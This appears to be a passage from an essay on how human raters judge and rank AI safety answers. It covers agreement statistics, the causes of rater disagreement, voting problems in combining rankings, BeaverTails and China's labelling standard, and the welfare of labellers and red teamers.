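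Agreement on Claude's answers alone was notably lower. Van Doren and Ford attribute this to Claude's many refusals rather than to disagreement about harm. This is plausible, because chance-corrected measures fall when nearly every item deserves the same label. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of answers. If each labels half the answers harmful, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each labels only a tenth harmful, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.44. Raters could therefore seem less reliable as models become safer, even if they judge answers the same way.

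The dataset in *Paved with True Intents* is near the opposite extreme. Its researchers kept only prompts that their trained classifiers gave a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. Six students rated prompts on a four-step scale. For the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, kappa was 0.55 after the researchers merged the four steps into two labels.

That is surprisingly close to the estimate of 0.63 for BeaverTails verdicts. A prompt that confuses a classifier isn't necessarily hard for a person. In about 40% of the comparisons between two students, both chose the same end of the scale. The researchers also removed 11% of the labels, mostly because students had flagged the prompts as too ambiguous to label, and this probably raised agreement.

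Items in the middle of the range tend to be the hardest to rate. *Online hate ratings vary by extremes* (2019) analysed 5,665 ratings of 1,133 social media comments and found the least agreement on moderately hateful ones. A developer could get a high agreement rate by choosing obvious cases, but would learn little about how raters handle answers that need judgement.

### When comparison helps

Suppose two raters judge the answers about the neighbour's dog. One calls the vague harmful answer unsafe because it agrees to help, and the other calls it safe because it gives no usable instructions. Their verdicts conflict, but both would call the detailed answer worse. Raters who compare the answers can therefore agree without sharing a view of where to draw the line between safe and unsafe.

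Two raters may both call two refusals safe but disagree when asked to rank them, because one values guidance and the other finds it preachy. Better instructions might resolve the disagreement, but more comparisons would help only if the developer wants to know how opinion divides.

Comparing answers is most useful when they would get the same verdict but clearly differ in harm, such as a vague answer and a detailed one. Separate verdicts are usually enough to tell a refusal from a detailed harmful answer. When two answers are nearly identical, allowing a tie is better than forcing a choice that another rater would reverse half the time.

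Ranking answers doesn't resolve disagreements about which harm matters more. Raters who disagree about whether exposing secrets is worse than theft will give conflicting orderings, however carefully they work. Before paying for a large set of rankings, a developer could have several raters order the same small sample of answers and check how often they agree on the order of two answers with the same verdict.

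## Why raters disagree with each other and with themselves

A developer who finds that raters order the same answers differently needs to know why before trying to fix it. A rater may have made a mistake. Two raters may have read an unclear rule differently, or they may care about different things. A rater may also have no settled view and pick an order only because the task requires one. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate mistakes, unclear rules and differences in values, while Ghafouri and colleagues concentrate on missing or unstable views. Each cause calls for a different response:

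| Cause | Example, using the answers about the neighbour's dog | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A rater skims the guided refusal and takes it for an offer of help | Check the work, and retrain or remove careless raters |
| Unclear rules | The rules don't say whether a vague answer counts as help | Rewrite the rules |
| Different values | One rater wants a refusal to offer advice, and another finds advice preachy | Keep both views in the data |
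| No settled view | A rater sees nothing to choose between two bare refusals but has to rank them | Discard the label or give it less weight |

Unclear rules and different values are hard to separate as causes of disagreement. A ban on offensive language doesn't settle whether a history lesson may quote a slur, so raters have to decide, and those with different values will decide differently.

### Mistakes and unclear rules

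Oesterling and colleagues tried to find the causes of disagreement from raters' verdicts alone, because asking raters for their reasons is expensive and people often misreport how they reached a decision. They trained an "annotator policy model" for each rater to predict that rater's verdicts. In its simplest form, the model is a short list of rules. Each rule combines features of a conversation, such as the user asking for advice and the AI changing the subject. If any rule applies, the predicted verdict is "unsafe". A developer can compare two raters' lists to see where they differ.

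To test the method, the researchers told GPT-4o to label answers as if weapons were harmless, and then as if drugs were. The policy models identified the difference from the labels. On part of BeaverTails, the rule lists correctly predicted 71% to 83% of the verdicts given by five language models and 91% of the dataset's human labels.

The team then used Google's *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), in which 123 people in the United States judged the last answer in each of 350 conversations, most of them attempts to provoke a chatbot. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" marked the answer as unsafe. A safety expert also labelled every conversation.

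Some raters mistakenly marked an answer unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the chatbot replied safely and the task was to judge only the answer. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of disagreeing with the user, or when it asked a friendly question about a harmful topic. The experts called these answers safe, but the rules didn't clearly cover them. Ranking would not remove this problem. A rater who thinks changing the subject amounts to accepting what the user said will rank that answer below a bare refusal, while another rater may rank it above.

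Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why. A rater who marks down an answer for changing the subject may have misunderstood the rules or may object on principle. Careless rating may also explain some of the patterns. Aroyo's team excluded 19 of the 123 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, but Oesterling and colleagues appear to have used all 123.

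The expert and the majority of raters gave different labels to 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have known the rules better. They may also be stricter than the public, and we can't tell from the labels alone which explanation is right.

Rules can also leave out things that raters care about. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, collected 5,372 comments from a study in which 637 people judged 1,000 AI-generated images. The task offered categories such as violent, sexual and stereotyped. In their comments, raters also mentioned fear, distorted faces and images that didn't match their descriptions. One image showed a sleeping man covered in what its description called red paint. Most raters classed it as violent, but one pointed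 out that, according to the description, it wasn't blood. The instructions would need to specify whether to judge the image alone or with its description.

Raters in this study also tended to think an image would harm other people more than it harmed them. If the question is only "how harmful is this?", each rater has to decide whose harm counts. But the comments may not represent everyone, because raters commented on only 17% of the images they saw and a third of the raters never commented.

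### Different values

Aroyo and colleagues recruited raters from several racial and age groups to see whether the groups judged safety differently. Latine raters agreed with each other most on a standard reliability measure, but White raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular label. Each racial group had only 13 to 25 people, so neither result is strong evidence about the wider population.

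Oesterling and colleagues found more specific differences in the same data. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the chatbot replied kindly, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education considered this unsafe, perhaps because it resembled medical advice, while those with less education considered it safe.

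In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured how much such differences matter. They had a language model write versions of 5,692 prompts at 11 levels of harm, from innocent to clearly dangerous, and selected 150, mostly from the middle levels. One hundred people in the United States rated every selected prompt from 0 to 100 and answered questions about their background, moral values and empathy.

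Raters who had experienced more online abuse gave higher harm ratings, and raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. But rater traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as a risk to children, explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation came from the prompts, so traits could not have explained much of it. Even so, recruiting a few people from each demographic group looks like a weak way to capture the range of views on harm.

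The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to predict an individual's ratings for 50 prompts after showing it examples from the other 100. Its average error was 25.4 points when the examples showed everyone's average ratings and 19.6 points when they showed the individual's own. Raters therefore differ in ways that are stable enough to predict. Part of the improvement probably comes from GPT-4.1 learning that some people give high scores to almost everything, which wouldn't affect how they rank answers.

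Not every stable difference concerns values. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two general-purpose datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair of answers. Excluding cases where everyone's preference was weak, they found that raters favoured different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each.

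Length was the most common cause of disagreement, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers, which some raters missed or took less seriously, contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. Refusals on safety grounds accounted for 16% of the MultiPref disagreements, and differences between two refusals for another 20%. Neither of these causes appeared in the HelpSteer2 sample. Raters who rank answers by harmlessness should care less about length, but they will often have to compare refusals.

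Reward models can hide these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict the combined 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2. When raters agreed on the better answer, the model's scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 on average. When some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the average difference was still 1.34. Training a language model on those scores would push it almost as strongly towards one side of a dispute as towards an answer that all raters preferred.

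### When there is no settled view

Researchers who study surveys have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a study published in 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that some people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random responses. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, apply this work to raters. They divide responses into four types:

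- A non-attitude is a response from someone with no preference, who answers because the task demands it. Developers should discard it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information, but developers should interpret it cautiously and improve the question.
- A measurement artifact comes from confusion or inattention. Developers should fix the task or screen the raters.
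- A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, even if the view isn't fully formed. Developers should train on it and allow for more than one view.

The researchers look for unreliable responses by checking whether each rater is consistent. This check can't detect a rater who interprets the question differently from everyone else but does so every time, such as someone who always takes "harmful" to mean "illegal".

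Their first test used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored answers from language models on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical answers to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, possibly because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. A third gave 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's question.

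The sample contained only inconsistent ratings, so these numbers don't show that most ratings lack a real preference. The classification also depends on the researchers' view that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, but a rater might have marked the greeting down because a better one appeared in the same conversation. More importantly for harm ratings, all 25 non-attitudes involved greetings, other pleasantries or factual questions. On prompts about contested values, the researchers mostly found constructed preferences.

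The second test used PluriHarms and concerned harm directly. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out seven pairs of similar prompts and considered three of the pairs equivalent, meaning both prompts made the same request in different words. In the 281 cases where the same person had rated both prompts in an equivalent pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time and were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time.

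The 16.7% figure depends heavily on the choice of prompts. One pair consisted of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and only 5% of raters scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart. The share was 23% for the other two pairs, which were about finding weaknesses in software and overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

The prompts may also not have been equivalent. One rater scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0, which is hard to defend. But raters on average scored one of them 15 points higher than the other, so many may have noticed the same difference in meaning or tone. The software prompts had nearly equal averages, so the large gaps there look more like inconsistency by individual raters.

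### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters for the 150 PluriHarms prompts and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. When they used only the more consistent half of the raters, the harmful-or-not label changed for 17 prompts, or 11%. When they used only the less consistent half, it changed for 11 prompts. They report that removing the more inconsistent raters reversed the label for 18.6% of prompts, but that figure appears to be the two results added together, which would overstate the effect.

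The measure of inconsistency is a larger problem. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. A rater whose scores vary as much within topics as across them counts as inconsistent. The measure doesn't use repeated or reworded prompts.

Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from harmless to dangerous, so prompts on the same topic could deserve very different scores. A rater who judged each prompt by its details could look inconsistent, while one who gave every prompt about self-harm an 85 would look reliable. This matters for ranking, which requires raters to tell mild cases from serious ones on the same topic.

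The more consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes labels too lenient. Another possible explanation is that some raters treat whole topics as dangerous, which makes their scores both higher and more uniform. In that case, removing the less consistent raters would make the labels stricter without making them more accurate.

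The researchers answer six objections to their position:

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Better statistical models of noise can deal with the inconsistency | Such models don't separate a missing view from one that depends on wording, and the errors lean towards leniency |
| Current methods work well enough because errors average out | Averaging may not remove errors that are systematic |
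| Repeating and rewording items costs too much | Even a small set of repeats helps, though the minimum useful number is unknown |
| The raters weren't paying attention | Raters who pass attention checks are inconsistent too, and the inconsistency varies with wording and content |
| Developers will depend less on human feedback in future | Safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on it |
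| Nobody knows how common or damaging the problem is | It occurs in two widely used datasets, but its wider extent and effects remain open questions |

The reply about noise models is less convincing if the measure of inconsistency is unreliable, because the evidence of leniency comes from that measure. The reply about inattention is also weakened because, in the PRISM test, the researchers used the type of content to help classify inconsistencies, so some link between content type and kind of inconsistency was inevitable. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

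### What carries over to rankings

Nearly all this evidence comes from scores for single items. Ranking helps if a rater is merely stricter on some days than on others, as it does when one rater is stricter than another.

Constructed preferences, which raters form while judging the answers, are harder to avoid. A rater may find a neutral answer balanced one day and evasive the next, which can change its place in the ranking. The other answers on the screen also affect what a rater notices, so a bare refusal may look good beside a detailed harmful answer but unhelpful beside a guided refusal.

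The four PluriHarms pairs that were not equivalent give a rough idea of how often raters would reverse an order. Ghafouri and colleagues decided which prompt in each pair should count as more harmful. Raters scored that prompt more than 15 points higher in 27% of cases and more than 15 points lower in 8%. In the other 65%, the scores were within 15 points of each other. When raters scored the prompts more than 15 points apart, they agreed with the expected order about three quarters of the time. If they had been required to rank the prompts, many of their choices in the close cases might have been little better than guesses.

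Some of the reversals may have been reasonable. The researchers expected a question about self-injury to seem less harmful if the user said they wanted to avoid the risks, but a rater who thinks people often lie about their intentions could disagree.

Developers can check whether a rater ranks consistently by showing them the same answers again in a different order. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They count any reversal of a choice between two answers as inconsistent. A repeated ranking of four answers tests six pairs at once, so it can show which of the rater's judgments are stable. If the two refusals about the dog swap places but both stay above the harmful answers, the developer can discard the order of the refusals and keep the rest.

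### Combining several raters' rankings

Majority voting can produce an order that makes no sense even when every rater is consistent. Suppose the user who wants revenge on a former partner gets three answers, which help expose the partner's secrets, steal their money or get them sacked. Three raters order the answers as follows:

| Rater's main concern | Least harmful | Middle | Most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
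| Livelihood | Secrets | Money | Job |
| Privacy | Money | Job | Secrets |
| Property | Job | Secrets | Money |

Two of the three raters consider exposing secrets less harmful than stealing money, two consider stealing money less harmful than getting the partner sacked, and two consider getting the partner sacked less harmful than exposing secrets. The majority's order is therefore circular.

Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, without ties, a cycle must exist whenever no answer beats all the others by majority. If three raters ordered three answers at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. Cycles should be rarer when the answers range from a refusal to a detailed harmful answer, because raters mostly agree on that order. They are more likely when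 several unsafe answers do different kinds of harm.

The Bradley–Terry model would give all three answers the same score, because each wins half its comparisons. Equal scores fairly summarize an even split, but they would also result if every rater had thought the three harms equal. If the developer had collected only the first two comparisons, the model would rank exposing secrets as least harmful and getting the partner sacked as most harmful, although two of the three raters would disagree with that order.

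A Bradley–Terry ranking can also contradict a clear majority of raters. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that, if every pair has the same number of judgements, the model orders answers the same way as the Borda count, a voting method that gives an answer one point each time a rater ranks it above another.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with colours that applies equally well to answers. Three raters order the answers B, A, C from least to most harmful, and two order them A, C, B. If an answer gets two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third, A gets 7 points, B gets 6 and C gets 2. A therefore ranks as the least harmful, although three of the five raters considered B the least harmful.

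This result may be sensible when ranking answers by harmfulness, although *Jackpot!* treats it as counterintuitive. Two of the five raters thought B was the worst answer, and none thought A was. A developer who wants to avoid serious objections could reasonably choose A.

Near-copies of an answer can change the result under Borda-like methods, which is harder to defend. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also describes this weakness. Suppose the model had produced a slightly worse copy of B, and every rater had placed it just below B. B would then get 11 points and A would get 9, so B would win even though no rater had changed their mind about A or B.

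Majority voting on verdicts can also hide the objections of particular groups. In the DICES data, Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups objected to some answers that the overall majority called safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not learn about those objections. The researchers suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so that an objection from any group counts. But a group that considers an answer safe can't overrule one that considers it harmful, so the combined rules could lead a model to refuse too much.

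*There are no solutions, only trade-offs* (Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant) found that existing ways of combining safety labels leave contradictions between the labels and hide differences that depend on a combination of traits, such as race and gender.

OpenAI faced the same problem with the rankings it collected from the public in 2025. It had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average, and disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. This average doesn't show whether most people disagreed occasionally or a minority disagreed often. OpenAI based its proposed changes to the rules on preferences that participants shared. It left their disagreements for later research, and acknowledged that on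 some questions no single default would satisfy everyone.

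## Organising the work and protecting the raters

Some disagreements between raters come from how a project divides the work. BeaverTails' first design failed, and Ji and colleagues describe what went wrong in an appendix.

### From one pass to two

For the first two weeks, raters decided whether each answer was safe and then ranked the answers to the same prompt, all in one pass. Raters and researchers disagreed so much about which answers were safe that much of the ranking data was unusable. They disagreed most sharply about whether a factual mistake makes an answer harmful, and about how a chatbot should handle contested topics such as gun control and the legalisation of marijuana.

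A wrong verdict can disrupt a whole ranking because the rules put every safe answer above every unsafe one. Most prompts in the smaller BeaverTails dataset had three answers. If a rater matches the researchers on 65% of verdicts, roughly the rate when the project began, all three verdicts will match on only 27% of these prompts (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65). At 90%, all three will match on 73%. These figures assume that the early agreement rates described single verdicts and that mistakes on different answers were unrelated. Mistakes probably clustered on the same prompts, so fewer rankings would have been affected than these figures suggest.

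Ji and colleagues concluded that their criteria for harm had been too simple. They replaced the single judgement with yes-or-no questions about 14 categories of harm and moved the ranking to a separate second stage. Agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%. They thought the questions made it easier for raters to understand what the researchers wanted.

The new design probably explains only part of the rise in agreement, which went from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months, or up about 25 percentage points. If the 15% also means percentage points, the redesign accounts for at most three fifths of that rise. Raters were also gaining practice, and the researchers discussed the raters' questions almost daily in April and May. No group of raters kept using the old design for comparison.

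Still, the project suggests that a developer who wants rankings that also separate safe answers from unsafe ones should settle the safe-or-unsafe verdicts before the ranking starts. One drawback is that every answer has to be read at least twice. Another is that raters in the second stage see the earlier verdicts and may defer to a wrong one instead of flagging it.

### Screening and checking the raters

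The researchers recruited raters through a labelling company, AIJet Data, which they paid more than the usual market rate so that it could be selective. Of the roughly 200 people who applied or were available, 70 qualified. All 70 had passed China's College English Test and scored at least 90% on a test marked against the researchers' own answers.

The checks continued after hiring. AIJet's quality team reviewed every label in a batch, and the researchers then examined at least 10% of those labels. They accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they examined, and could reject it only after at least two of them had inspected it. They rejected every batch in the first two weeks, and AIJet urgently asked for in-person meetings.

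Sampling makes this kind of check less exact. Suppose the researchers examine 100 labels from a batch of 1,000. The batch would have about a one-in-three chance of passing if they agreed with 88% of all its labels, and about a one-in-six chance of failing if they agreed with 92%. Since agreement eventually settled between 88% and 92%, some batches probably passed or failed by chance.

A pass mark set this way measures how closely raters share the researchers' view of harm. Some of the roughly 130 people who did not pass were probably careless or had misread the instructions, but others may have understood the task and disagreed with the researchers about gun control. The rise in agreement during the project is similarly ambiguous, because agreement would rise whether raters learned to apply a rule or to guess the researchers' answers.

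A developer sometimes needs raters to conform. A rater who fails to notice that an answer names a poison and a dose should fail the test, whatever their opinions. But a high score on contested topics is no evidence that the public would agree with the labels. Ji and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They thought requiring 100% agreement would be unrealistic and commercially unworkable, and might add more of their own biases to the data. They also acknowledged that their raters had similar cultural backgrounds. A developer could reduce the problem by scoring candidates only on questions that facts or written rules clearly settle.

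The 90% standard also seems to have worked better for verdicts than for rankings. BeaverTails raters agreed with each other on 82% of verdicts, about what a 90% match with the researchers would produce, but on only 61% of harmlessness orderings. The quality checks may have focused on verdicts, or AIJet's team may have corrected the rankings before the researchers saw them.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. It screened candidates with a test of how well they recognised potentially harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without giving them the test. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and the unscreened ones 77.3%.

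Screening therefore didn't make raters agree more. It may still have worked, because people chosen for their sensitivity to different groups might notice more reasons to disagree. The figures describe preferences for overall quality, so we can't tell from them whether the screened raters were better at recognising harm. Only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained sensitive content.

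### A national standard for labelling

China has turned many of these practices into a national standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), which Peking University helped draft, took effect on 1 November 2025. A sales listing for the document, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), classes it as a recommended standard, which normally means companies can choose whether to adopt it.

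The standard covers both scores and rankings of several answers to one prompt. Organisations that follow it must train raters and then test them on the law, the labelling rules, the software, data security and the ability to recognise risks. Only raters who pass may work, and they must repeat the training and test periodically or after a major change to the rules.

Raters label the data, reviewers check it, arbitrators settle disagreements, and supervisors inspect samples of everyone's work. The rater and the reviewer on a task must be different people. A reviewer must approve every safety label, and the organisation must discard any batch in which more than 5% of the safety labels fail the checks. The 5% limit is stricter than the BeaverTails mark of 90% agreement with the researchers, if a failed check is equivalent to a disagreement.

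One requirement, that the preferred answer in safety data must not contain any safety risk, could limit what developers learn from rankings. The vague and detailed answers about poisoning the neighbour's dog could not form a pair, because even the less harmful one agrees to help. This rule would have excluded more than a third of the safety pairs in Meta's Llama 2 data. A developer could comply by including a refusal in every set of answers. It is less clear how the rule applies to an unsafe answer in the middle of a ranking, which is better than one answer and worse than another.

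The arbitrator replaces the raters' disagreement with a single label, sends the item back, or discards it. The organisation must record the decision but does not have to pass the conflicting opinions on to the developer. This process works much better for disagreements caused by mistakes or unclear rules than for those caused by differences in values.

The choice of which values the labels should reflect is partly political here. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of an earlier draft of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A rater who considers such criticism harmless could fail the test for recognising risks. The draft also recommended that safety labels make up at least 30% of the fine-tuning data, while the final standard recommends at least 3% of all labels.

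The standard contains detailed measures to protect the data, including access controls for labelling rooms and logs of each person's activity. It does not cover raters' mental health, exposure to disturbing material or pay.

### How much raters have to read

Ranking can reduce the amount of harmful text that raters read. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and requires reading each answer once. If raters judge the six pairs separately, they read each answer three times, for a total of 12 readings. With n answers, judging every pair separately takes n − 1 times as much reading, so nine answers would require 72 readings instead of nine.

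In BeaverTails, answers averaged 61 words and prompts averaged 14. The table applies those lengths to the dog example, in which two of the four answers are harmful, at an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute.

| | One ranking of four answers | Six separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers read | 4 | 12 |
| Words read, including prompts | About 260 | About 820 |
| Readings of a harmful answer | 2 | 6 |
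| Reading time | 1 minute 5 seconds | 3 minutes 25 seconds |

At $8 an hour, a wage within the range that BeaverTails raters earned, the reading costs about 14 cents for the ranking and 46 cents for the pairs.

Ranking four answers saves a smaller share of the time once thinking is counted as well as reading. If raters spend 20 seconds on each of the six comparisons in either format, the ranking takes about three minutes and judging the pairs separately takes about five and a half. Raters also reread answers they have half forgotten, and they do this more often with four answers on the screen than with two. Ranking requires a third of the reading, but the six pairs it produces contain less information than six independent judgements.

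An interface could rank four answers without showing the rater all six possible pairs. If a rater finds A less harmful than B, and B less harmful than C, the software can infer that A is less harmful than C. This takes at most five comparisons for four answers, and at most 19 instead of 36 for nine. The rater only has to consider two texts at a time. However, this method can't detect cases where the rater would have judged C less harmful than A if shown that pair.

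Ranking also requires closer reading than labelling. A rater giving a binary label can stop reading the detailed answer about the dog as soon as the AI agrees to help. To compare it with another harmful answer, the rater has to read to the end and think about which set of instructions would do more damage. When several answers describe violence or abuse, the rater has to keep the details of all of them in mind to compare them. This could make each reading more upsetting, even though there are fewer readings. The best-known accounts of harm to raters concern labelling and red teaming, so they don't show which effect is larger.

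Large projects expose raters to a lot of harmful material in any format. If 70 people had shared the 333,963 verdicts in the larger BeaverTails dataset equally, each would have judged about 4,800 answers, about 2,600 of them unsafe, not counting the ranking stage. Checking adds to the exposure. AIJet's quality team reviewed the same material, and the Chinese standard requires at least two people to read every safety item.

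### Evidence of harm to raters

The most detailed public account is a TIME article, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). Perrigo interviewed four people who had labelled text for OpenAI at the outsourcing firm Sama, and reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. About three dozen workers classified passages, many apparently taken from the internet, that described sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, so that OpenAI could build a filter for toxic text. The workers did not rank a model's answers.

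All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions of a scene from a passage and described the experience as torture. They were entitled to see counsellors, but all four said the sessions were unhelpful and rare because of pressure to be productive. Sama disputed several parts of their account:

| | Workers' account or documents | Sama's response |
|---|---|---|
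| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, according to three workers | 70 |
| Pay after tax | About $1.32 to $2 an hour | $1.46 to $3.74 an hour |
| Counselling | Two workers said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused individual ones | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

The disagreement about workload matters for both the workers and the data. Labelling 250 passages in nine hours leaves just over two minutes for each, compared with almost eight for a target of 70. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At 240 words a minute, a 1,000-word passage takes more than four minutes to read, so a worker with the higher target would have to skim the long passages or make up the time on others.

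Four anonymous interviews can't show how common lasting harm was among the three dozen workers, and people who had suffered may have been more willing to talk. The documents support the account of pay and contracts better than the account of psychological effects. But the interviews are good evidence that some workers found the work very distressing, and that a formal right to counselling did not give them help they considered useful.

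*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of professional AI testers who do red teaming in companies, similarly found that most employers offered no formal psychological support. Testers relied on each other or put up with the distress alone. One interviewee said that staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health. Another worked on a red team made up entirely of four part-time interns. Interviews like these can show how such problems arise, but not how many testers develop a disorder.

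The study also describes social pressure. Colleagues defending the product often outnumbered the testers, and one tester said their boss had hinted at the start that they should not be too harsh. This pressure makes the job lonelier and could also affect the results, since a tester who wants to avoid conflict may report fewer problems or describe them more mildly.

Pendse and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that the unmet mental health needs of red teamers are a workplace safety problem. They compare red teaming with the work of actors, mental health professionals, conflict photographers and social media content moderators. Anthropic's red teamers had to play someone with bad intentions, as an actor might, and also read the AI's answers, much as moderators read posts. A rater who only ranks finished answers mostly avoids the role-playing but still has to read the answers.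 The comparisons suggest sensible precautions, although safeguards that help in other professions may not help raters.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* reports that Perrigo's earlier investigation of Facebook's moderators in Kenya, who also worked for Sama, led to a lawsuit against Facebook and a successful vote to form a union. A lawsuit shows what workers allege, but a court must still decide whether the allegations are true. Even a finding in the moderators' favour would apply only partly to people who read short texts, because the moderators watched images and videos of extreme violence and abuse.

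### Safeguards

The BeaverTails paper describes decent basic working conditions. Raters worked eight hours a day on weekdays and earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, roughly two to two and a half times Beijing's minimum wage of $3.55. A university committee reviewed the project's ethics. The paper explains the quality checks at length but does not mention counselling, a right to refuse upsetting material or a limit on exposure to it.

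#### Opting out

Letting raters refuse a topic takes little effort and protects those who already know what will upset them. Anthropic's red teamers could easily avoid such topics because they wrote their own prompts. A rater who receives a set of answers to rank needs a warning before opening it, so a person or program must sort the material first.

The right to refuse work means little if refusing lowers a rater's pay. OpenAI told Perrigo it had understood that Sama's workers could decline any work without a penalty. But the most junior workers received a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. Losing the bonus would have cut their income, excluding commission, by almost 30%. When Sama ended the contracts early, most of the workers moved to jobs without the bonus and others lost their jobs. One worker said that the workers had told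 managers the work was a way to provide for their families.

Refusing tasks can also push the work onto other people. In *Organization Matters*, one interviewee described a team in which men who felt uncomfortable testing sexual content moved to other work or left, until women were doing all of that testing. Managers who let people opt out therefore need to watch who takes over the work.

Letting raters decline topics may also change the data. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more online abuse gave higher harm ratings. If these raters avoid prompts about abuse, those who remain may judge the prompts more leniently. This doesn't justify making anyone read them, but developers could record how many raters declined each topic and treat its labels with more caution when many did.

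#### Limiting exposure

A limit on raters' exposure should count harmful texts or the time spent reading them, rather than tasks. Ranking nine answers and judging one answer each count as a single task, but the ranking may involve nine times as much disturbing text. The count could come from the logs that the Chinese standard requires for security, together with the safety labels that raters have already given.

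Mixing harmful material with ordinary prompts would spread raters' exposure over more days, and hiring more people would spread it over more raters, but neither would reduce the total unless the project collected fewer judgements. Ranking lets raters compare the same number of pairs with fewer readings, which helps if comparing answers more closely isn't more distressing. Developers can also avoid asking for comparisons they don't need. If they only want to block every answer that helps someone poison a dog, raters don't have to decide which of two such answers is worse.

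#### Hiding text

An interface can blur an answer until the rater chooses to reveal it. This gives the rater some warning and control, but a rater comparing two harmful answers must eventually read both.

Hiding only some details might work better. In the example about the dog, software could hide the name of the substance and the dose, and a rater could still see that one answer supplies them and the other doesn't. This would also keep raters from learning dangerous information. The method would fail when the ranking depends on a hidden detail, such as a dose that may or may not be enough to kill the dog. Developers would need to check, on a small sample of less disturbing answers, that people give the same rankings with and without the hidden text.

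#### Counselling and contact with others

Counselling helps only if people can use it during working hours without falling behind. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that strict performance targets, insecure jobs and an unsafe working atmosphere can all keep workers from seeing a therapist, even when their company offers a support programme. Stigma and a shortage of therapists also make it harder to get help. Support is harder to organise for the many raters who work across several companies or countries.

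According to the paper, contact with other people in similar jobs is one of the most effective forms of support. Workers may avoid describing the material to friends or family to protect them from it. Non-disclosure agreements have kept workers from speaking about their conditions, and a broad agreement could discourage them from talking to each other too. A company can protect confidential prompts without forbidding raters to discuss how the work affects them.

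Regular contact with the researchers may also help in a practical way, because a rater whose question goes unanswered may spend longer on disturbing material and still have to guess. BeaverTails raters could send in questions almost every day. At Sama, a worker asked OpenAI how to label an explicit story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, and the document Perrigo saw contained no reply.

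#### Pay

Paying raters by the hour removes the direct reward for rushing. With a fixed price per task, a rater who reads all four answers carefully earns less per hour than one who skims them. The price per task would also have to rise with the number and length of the answers, or raters would earn less per hour on long rankings.

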